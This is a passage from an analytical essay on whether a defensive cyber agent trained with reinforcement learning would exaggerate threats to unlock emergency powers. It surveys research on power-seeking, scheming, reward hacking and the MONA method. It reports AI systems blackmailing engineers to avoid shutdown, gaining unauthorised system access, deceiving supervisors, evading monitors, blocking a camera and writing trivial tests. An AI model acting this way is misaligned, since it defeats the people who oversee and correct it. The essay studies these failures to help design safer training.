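Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also distinguishes usefulness from pursuit. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail. He warns that people who say an AI system "will be incentivised" to get something may mean only that having it would be valuable. Whether it is rational to try also depends on what the system would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. The calculation for the cyber agent already includes what the agent would give up and the risks, so it avoids this mistake.

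Gallow then asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats its desires as a random sample from all possible ones. In his model, no outcome is more likely than any other to satisfy the agent, and we can't infer how much it likes one outcome from how much it likes another. An outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about, so the agent may like or dislike an action for its own sake.

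In a one-off choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are, so its desires give us no reason to expect power-seeking. Gallow finds weak biases when there are more options, or when one decision leads to another.

Agents with random desires lean towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average of how much the agent likes each possible result, and averages tend to be middling. An action with a certain result is therefore more likely to be the agent's favourite, and also more likely to be its least favourite. If the agent's liking for every outcome follows the same normal distribution, the spread of its expected value for an action is proportional to

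√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible results. A certain result gives 1, and four equally likely results give 1/2. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the agent has about a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, and about a 29% chance of choosing the one that leaves most.

These agents also tend to keep their present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose a. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it keeps its desires two times in three.

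For much the same reason, they tend to choose actions that leave them more choices later, as in the hub example. In a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one, the agent will probably pass up the first prize.

Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards power or survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires may be much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. He also notes that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

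One weakness of this model is that it treats the agent's preferences about similar outcomes as unrelated. An agent that likes having 100 servers safe will probably also like having 99 safe. Anything that protects servers would then help it reach many of the outcomes it likes, which is closer to what Bostrom meant.

Two of Gallow's biases have opposite effects on whether an agent would make a false threat report. Emergency mode gives the agent more choices later, which favours exaggerating the threat. A 20% risk of detection leaves more to chance, which counts slightly against exaggerating. The formula gives about 0.82 for an 80/20 gamble, compared with 1 for a certain result.

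But the cyber agent's developers trained it to stop intruders, so its desires aren't a random sample. They wrote the emergency provision because the extra permissions help with that task. If the training worked even roughly as intended, the agent has an objective that emergency mode helps it achieve. Gallow acknowledges that training an AI system for a task might well give it a desire to do that task, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument. Such a desire would make a defensive AI's incentive predictable without a theorem about most possible goals.

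Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous versions of the thesis. This objection is weaker when the objective is specific. For example, isolating an infected server clearly raises the chance of stopping an intruder.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that rational agents have to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time the failure comes. One reply in an online discussion of the paper is based on its example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal unless she presses a button on the first day. According to the reply,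 Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal at that point. Southan defends the paper on the grounds that its target is narrow and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

The dispute over goal preservation has little bearing on emergency provisions, because an agent can exaggerate a report whether or not it would protect its goals from later change. The dispute would become relevant if emergency mode let the agent postpone its own retraining.

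### Ranking positions by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that Gallow and Thorstad attack. He measures the power of a position by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random goals, but he assumes less about them. He requires only that no outcome gets special treatment, that we rule out no set of preferences in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

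If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set. Gallow had dismissed a similar result as uninteresting, since an ability gained without giving anything up is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents would make sacrifices or take risks for power. He adds that they cover some familiar cases, such as survival. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have if it were destroyed.

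Few real choices are so clear-cut, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can reliably predict which of two positions an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a pair of positions like the following. There are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. If an outcome is worth 1 when it satisfies the agent and 0 when it doesn't, the two positions have these expected values:

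| Agent | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers X, and one that is hard to please prefers Y, so we can't say which position gives an agent more useful power until we know which kind it is.

This is less of a problem for an emergency provision, because the rule specifies the extra power in advance. Emergency mode only adds to the plans available to the agent, so Tarsney can rank the two modes without knowing what the agent wants. Designers could change this by having emergency mode also remove some powers. If the agent gained permission to isolate servers but lost the ability to install software, neither mode would include all the options of the other, and we would need to know the agent's objective to say which mode it preferred.

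The ranking compares the two modes but not the ways of getting from one to the other. Tarsney considers an agent that must risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. If that position's lotteries extend in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk. If the position only adds some lotteries, the agent may not accept any risk. Permission to isolate servers probably only adds some lotteries, since some objectives don't require it.

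Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would be at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants, so the agent may accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. In a world like ours, with many powerful actors, seeking power is usually risky and can mean giving up attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. A cyber agent with emergency control of one company's network is far from having absolute power over the world. But if its objective depends only on the state of that network, full administrative control could give it nearly everything it wants.

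An agent might also be averse to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. Developers know more than that, because they train AI systems to be honest and to respect limits. They still need to find out whether the results of that training will hold in an emergency unlike anything it covered.

### Do trained values hold in new situations?

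Thorstad cites conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as evidence that language models have competing values. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that a system with this much moral understanding is much less likely to pursue a badly stated goal at all costs.

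But what a model says about ethics may differ from what it does as an agent with a task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated such a gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid shutdown. The researchers attributed this largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it wasn't enough for agents. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to a particular character.

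The researchers then tried several ways to fix the problem. They tested the model in scenarios where it had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. But direct training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A developer who relied on such training could see less misbehaviour in the tests without making the model much safer in general.

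Training data that was less similar to the test worked better. In one dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. Training on it matched the best result from the test-like data with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the model's results in the broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

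Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning, which is training meant to instil good behaviour, could adopt different values depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. This is a practical example of the ambiguity Krakovna and Kramar describe, in which several goals fit the same training. It also shows that developers can influence which values a model ends up with, so the result needn't be random.

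There is also some encouraging evidence that known problems can be fixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents needed benchmarks that measured each failure, so a developer would need a good way to measure false emergency reports before using this approach to reduce them.

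Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, is less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. Failures have also occurred outside fictional tests. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that deliberately ran them without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

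Training can produce values that hold in unfamiliar situations, as Thorstad expects, but not reliably enough for a company to assume they will hold during its first real emergency. Exaggeration is an especially hard case because it may not clearly conflict with those values. A model that would refuse to invent an intrusion might still rate an ambiguous scan as severe, since overrating a threat can look like caution. Motivated reasoning would make this more likely when the higher rating also unlocks permissions that help with the task.

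## The case that short-horizon training removes the motive

An agent that cares only about the near future would leave emergency powers alone even if it lacked good values, because permissions that become useful next week don't affect its choices now. In the earlier calculation, a cyber agent that looked only one period ahead had no reason to cause a crisis.

The strongest argument that trained agents would have no motive to create emergencies is that reinforcement learning gives credit only for what happens within an episode. Suppose an agent defends against one simulated attack per episode, and it spends part of an episode leaving a way in for a worse attack next month, which would get it wider permissions. The agent loses points during the episode, and the benefit comes too late to count towards its score. Training therefore weakens this behaviour whenever it appears. Planning months ahead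 also takes effort that the agent could spend on the current attack. After many thousands of episodes, we might expect a system that handles one attack well and is indifferent to the next.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

People who call a system myopic may be making any of three claims:

- The training objective counts only short-term reward.
- The learned system cares only about the short term.
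- The system has no stable goals at all.

Developers choose the training objective, so they can largely check whether it is short-sighted by looking at how they divide up training and which rewards they count. They have to study the learned system's behaviour to find out what it cares about, because a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee that the system cares only about the short term. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

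A system can have a very stable goal and still care only about the short term. In every game it plays, a chess program may aim only to win that game. Such a program would have no use for permissions that arrive after the game, but it might value ones that arrive during it.

If a system had no stable goals, it would have no motive to seek extra permissions, though it could still raise false alarms out of habit.

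### Does training with reward make an agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the common assumption that a reinforcement learning agent will try to get as much reward as it can, although he had led the work on the power-seeking theorem. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect training to produce many such agents.

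In one of his examples, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its network is probably processing things like where the rubbish is and how to pick it up. The button press strengthens the processing that led to the action, so the system gets better at finding and picking up rubbish. It may later work out that the button changes its behaviour. But its training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button itself.

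Turner argues that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that try to maximise it.

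A note from 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Turner also allows that training on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could strengthen thoughts about reward, because these would help with all the tasks. Most of today's agents train on many tasks, and they start out as language models, a kind of agent he had not yet analysed. A later online question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

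If Turner is right, the cyber agent probably wouldn't seek emergency powers to raise its score. But he expects agents to care about things that accompanied reward in training, and those goals needn't be short-term. He relies on this when he explains why an intelligent agent that cares about putting rubbish in bins would avoid the reward button. Pressing it would change what the agent cares about, and less rubbish would then end up in bins. Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote that the agent would probably want control over the button to protect its values, which would be seeking power for a reason other than reward. An agent that cares about keeping intruders out could likewise want emergency powers for years to come.

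It also matters whether the agent keeps learning after release. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states a system tries to bring about from the measure that training uses to judge its success. Once training stops, the system only chooses actions, but if it keeps learning, the measure continues to shape what it tries to bring about. This would apply to a defensive agent that learned from real incidents. Each time it handled an emergency with wide permissions and scored well, training could reinforce anything it had done to cause that emergency.

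### Goals within and beyond the episode

Carlsmith returned to horizons in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether training could produce systems that behave well in order to gain power later. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes the system to care about consequences. A within-episode goal concerns only that period, such as stopping the current simulated attack. A beyond-episode goal also concerns what happens afterwards, such as keeping the network safe for years.

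Training gives no credit for what happens after the episode, but it doesn't necessarily discourage goals that extend beyond it. An agent that wants to keep intruders out forever and one that wants to keep them out until the simulation ends would act the same way in most simulated attacks and earn the same scores. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not have time limits by default. To care only about the current episode, a system would need some idea of where the episode ends.

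The two goals lead to different behavior when the agent can give up points now for an advantage later. If it does, its score falls, and training weakens the long-term goal behind that choice. Developers could create such opportunities on purpose, but this works less well on an agent that understands it is in training. Such an agent might expect a low score to lead to changes in its goals, which would give it a long-term reason to score well now. It would then pass up the opportunities, and training would not weaken its long-term goal.

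Carlsmith's personal estimate was that there is about a 25% chance of this kind of scheming if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to do it. That estimate is compatible with the view that short episodes usually produce short-term goals, but a company can't rely on that view without testing its own system.

### Learning to get around a limit

Even an agent that cares about the future may not learn to avoid its safety limits. When the cyber agent tries to isolate a server in normal mode, the permission system could block the action or replace it with an alert. Researchers call this action modification, and some learning algorithms ignore it.

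*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that would learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

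They prove that an algorithm called Q-learning already has this property, while a close relative called Sarsa lacks it but needs only a simple change to gain it. Both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward, r, plus the discounted value of the next situation, s′. They differ in how they value that next situation:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in s′)

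The discount γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose that isolating a server is worth 10, and that in normal mode the permission system replaces this action with an alert worth 2. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to reaching this situation, as if the agent could isolate the server, while Sarsa assigns 2. In emergency mode, which removes the limit, both assign 10. The Q-learning agent therefore has no incentive to enter emergency mode, but the Sarsa agent would give up as much as 8 to get there.

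The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so interruptions have to let some actions through. If the permission system blocked isolation every time in normal mode, the agent would never learn what isolation was worth there, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this work to other limits and algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They split Sarsa into two versions. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that actually took place, as above, while Virtual Sarsa learns from the one the agent would have chosen. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

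In one of their environments, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating adds 1 in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates what it would do. If it cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. In a second environment, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. In a third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

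| Algorithm | Simulation or reality | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to cheat and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to cheat and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves well when simulated, then cheats in reality | Yes | No |

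The results for the first environment were the same in all 100 training runs. Empirical Sarsa does something close to seeking emergency mode, since it moves to a situation where the limit doesn't apply. The evolution strategy earns the most by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they earn less, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. But because these agents ignore modified actions, they also fail to account for damage to their own ability to act, as in the whisky example.

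Choosing one of the indifferent algorithms would not be enough to make emergency provisions safe, because, as Langlois and Everitt point out, the result depends on whether the designer treats an intervention as a modified action or as part of the environment. When a language-model agent sends a command and gets an error message back, training would normally record the command as the agent's action and the error as the environment's response. Even Q-learning could then learn that the command fails in normal mode and works in emergency mode. Developers also usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are more like the evolution strategy than Q-learning in that they reinforce whatever came before a high score while the limits were in force.

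### MONA: one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, take a different approach. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), makes training itself short-sighted and gets its foresight from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest total of present and future reward. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

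immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want, through steps that work only in combination. Exaggerating a threat to use the resulting permissions would be an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest report earns the cyber agent 1 point of approval and an exaggerated one earns 0.5, because the overseer finds the evidence thin. The agent then takes four more steps, each worth 1 point in normal mode and 3 in emergency mode. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to exaggerate, because exaggeration totals 0.5 + 12 = 12.5 points and honesty totals 1 + 4 = 5. Under MONA, it learns to be honest, because the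 later steps don't count towards the report's score and the honest report gets more approval.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using Everitt and colleagues' causal test. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. Even if a MONA agent predicts that a false report would unlock useful permissions later, training gives it no credit for using them.

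They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model got lower scores in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

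In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model came close to this limit. The ordinary model exceeded it, having learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which the monitor almost never detected.

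The third was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the original project's data from a version with a neural network. Ordinary training produced camera-blocking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The MONA team's follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that the method also removed camera-blocking from an agent that had already learned it.

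All three tasks are simple, and the team designed them to make hacking possible. Still, the camera task resembles an emergency provision quite closely, because the agent works to remove a restriction and then benefits from its absence.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An agent trained this way can't easily learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until they saw how it worked out. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. The method can still produce an agent better than its overseer. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But it will usually earn less reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way, and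 in 2025 the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, in which developers could still detect and fix reward hacking.

When an agent defends against attacks, giving up unfamiliar strategies may be worthwhile for some decisions and not for others. An unfamiliar way of tracking an intruder could be valuable, but a security team should want to understand an unfamiliar reason for declaring an emergency first. Because the overseer gives approval during training, careful review at that stage wouldn't slow the finished agent down in a real attack.

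The overseer must also judge actions without waiting to see how they turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues varied the loan experiment by basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the hidden signals about nationality came back. For the cyber agent, the equivalent mistake would be to approve an alarming report because the agent then contained the incident quickly. The emergency permissions would have helped it do that, so the agent would be rewarded for writing a report that unlocked them.

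Good approval may be hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with simple learned models. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath mostly ran each setup once, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore leaves it unclear whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

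MONA changes what training rewards, so it addresses only the first of the three claims about myopia. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage. The follow-up post adds that MONA does not directly address cases where a system learns the wrong goal from correct rewards, as the CoinRun agent did. A model could acquire a long-term concern for network security in earlier training and keep it through any number of one-step updates.

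### When short-sighted training selects for long-term influence

Short-horizon training can also unintentionally favour long-term effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can influence the situations they will face later. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. The paper's experiments show that changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive that a short horizon had hidden.

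In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward, while cooperating always adds a full point to the next one. An agent that cares only about the current reward should defect, and agents trained by a basic short-sighted method almost always did.

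Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained several agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated, especially in large groups. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but agents that had cooperated earlier were in better situations when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them more often.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning that gave no weight to the future got stuck on cooperation in three out of five runs. An agent that habitually cooperates has usually cooperated on its previous move too, so it usually gets 0, while one that habitually defects usually gets −1/2. Cooperation therefore looks better in the agent's experience, although defecting would earn half a point more than cooperating on any given move.

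A security company could create an outer loop without thinking of it as training. Suppose it runs several versions of its agent on live networks and each month copies the ones that stopped the most attacks. A version that tends to exaggerate will spend more of the month in emergency mode, where its wider permissions help it stop attacks. The company will then copy it, even if no version ever planned beyond the next minute. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training actually applies pressure, so an episode for these agents would last at least a month, however the engineers used the word.

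Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the problem by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investments benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most versions of the test, though it stayed as high as 20% in some. The method didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. For the cyber agent, a simpler precaution would be to start every training episode on a fresh network in normal mode, so that no permissions carry over. This is only possible in simulation, because a company can't reset its customers' networks.

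### An emergency within one episode

Short horizons protect against systems creating or exaggerating emergencies only if the benefit arrives after the horizon ends. A single simulated attack may well include the false report, the wider permissions that follow and the successes they make possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then reinforce the false report because it led to those successes. As the one-period example showed, a system can benefit from exaggerating without planning ahead.

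Episodes also have to be long enough for the work developers want agents to do. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they usually finish faster than the person would. Developers rarely publish how long their training episodes are, but if they score an agent on the final result, the episode has to cover the whole task. Every step that contributed to the result, including a request for more permissions, can then get credit for it.

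Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts real rewards for a set number of steps and relies on approval after that. Longer horizons generally make agents more capable but also give them more opportunities for multi-step hacking. In the camera task, agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. Even a slightly longer horizon could give the cyber agent a reason to exaggerate. With the numbers above, if it counted the reward from just one step after its report, honesty would earn 1 + 1 = 2 and exaggeration would earn 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

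Training with a single-step horizon removes that advantage, but the agent is still rewarded for the overseer's approval of the report itself. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. If the overseer would rather see ten false alarms than miss one attack, and gives the exaggerated report 1.2 points instead of 0.5, MONA will teach the agent to exaggerate too.

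## The case that training can reward exaggeration without a long-term goal

A system can learn to exaggerate threats without being an idealized maximizer, planning beyond the next few minutes, or understanding why alarming reports lead to higher scores.

### How alarming reports spread

Suppose the cyber agent trains on thousands of simulated attacks. Its behaviour varies by chance, so it describes the same ambiguous scan as routine in most attempts and as the start of an intrusion in a few. The alarming reports unlock emergency permissions, which help the agent finish more tasks and score higher, so training makes it more likely to write alarming reports.

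Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of reports are alarming at first, and that an attempt scores 3 on average after an alarming report and 1 after a calm one. If each round of training weights the two kinds of report in proportion to their average scores, the odds of an alarming report triple every round, and the share of alarming reports rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. Real algorithms take smaller steps, but they also make alarming reports more common for as long as the difference in scores lasts.

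Biologists use the Price equation to describe this kind of selection. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait perfectly, it is

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness.

Here the score serves as fitness, and the trait is 1 for an alarming report and 0 for a calm one. In the first round, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 0.18 and the average score is 1.2. The share of alarming reports therefore rises by 0.18 / 1.2 = 0.15, from 10% to 25%.

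*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to the training of language models. In its simplest experiment, a small policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Alarming language could therefore spread even if it never helped the agent gain permissions. For example, if an agent tends to write urgent reports when it investigates thoroughly, training that rewards the thoroughness could also strengthen the urgency.

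Training can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, ask whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers expands what a model can do or mainly amplifies good answers it could already give. Amplification would be enough to produce exaggeration, because language models were trained on many urgent security warnings and can already write similar ones. Even if only one report in a thousand were alarming at first, alarming reports would be the majority after seven rounds of training if each round tripled the ratio of alarming reports to other reports.

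Training stops rewarding exaggeration if the agent's permissions in training don't depend on its reports, or if the penalty for a false alarm exceeds the reward the agent gets from the permissions. In this example, deducting more than 2 points for each false alarm would make calm reports about routine scans score higher than false alarms. Developers can apply this deduction consistently in simulation, where they know which attacks are real.

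### What the score counts

An agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets instead of finishing the race, because the game gave it points for hitting targets. Rewarding a defensive agent for each threat it stops could have a similar effect, because it can earn more reward when there are more threats to stop.

The table compares four ways of scoring one hour of the cyber agent's work, again with invented numbers. An honest agent stops two real attacks and reports five scans as routine. An exaggerating agent reports all seven events as attacks and says it stopped them. Its emergency permissions help it remove the real intruders faster. A third agent leaves a password exposed, which leads to three extra attacks, and then stops all five.

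| What the score counts | Honest | Exaggerates | Lets attackers in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats the agent reports stopping | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Real attacks stopped | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Minutes of intruder access, as a loss | −10 | −4 | −40 |
| Minutes of intruder access plus minutes of lost work for staff, as a loss | −15 | −34 | −60 |

Counting only real attacks removes the reward for inventing them, but the agent can still gain by letting attackers in. Scoring the agent on how little access intruders get removes that reward too, because extra attacks can only lower the score. The agent can still raise its score by exaggerating, though, because emergency permissions help it end real intrusions sooner. An honest agent scores best only when the measure also penalizes the disruption that emergency action causes.

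Rewarding an agent for reducing the threat level is riskier than rewarding it for keeping the level low. Suppose the company gives the agent one point for each point the threat level falls and deducts nothing when it rises. An agent that lets the level climb from 20 to 80 and then brings it back down earns 60 points, and can do it again the next day. If the agent also loses a point for each point the level rises, its total is the starting level minus the final level, so letting the level rise and then lowering it again earns nothing.

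Someone other than the agent also has to measure the threat level. If the threat level is based on the agent's own reports, the agent can score well by describing a real intrusion as routine, which may be worse than exaggerating one.

### Habits and reward-seeking

An agent that has learned to exaggerate may do so out of habit or because it expects exaggeration to score well. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would score well and acting accordingly. The boat agent hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward. A coding model could seek reward without hacking it if it noticed a way to cheat on its tests but wrote honest code because it expected a grader to catch the cheating.

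Habits fit well with what *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) calls cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a system's actions, can be activated by particular contexts, and gain or lose influence through selection. For the cyber agent, one pattern might be to choose the highest severity rating whenever the evidence is ambiguous. The agent could do this without representing the rating as false or connecting it with the permissions that follow.

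Deliberate reward-seeking doesn't require a long-term goal either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode. That is enough motive to exaggerate if exaggerating raises the reward within that episode.

If the company announced that it would audit every alarming report and heavily penalize false alarms, an agent that exaggerates out of habit would probably continue until further training corrected it. A reward-seeker might stop as soon as it read the announcement, and start again if it learned that the audits had stopped. It might also find ways to exaggerate that it had never tried in training. The habit should be easier to catch in ordinary tests, because the agent would exaggerate even when it gained nothing by doing so.

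### Experiments on reward-seeking

A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to help its users whenever the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed this. For a style f, such as single quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

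(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

The disagreement between the grader and the users is essential because a model that read only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style for their sake.

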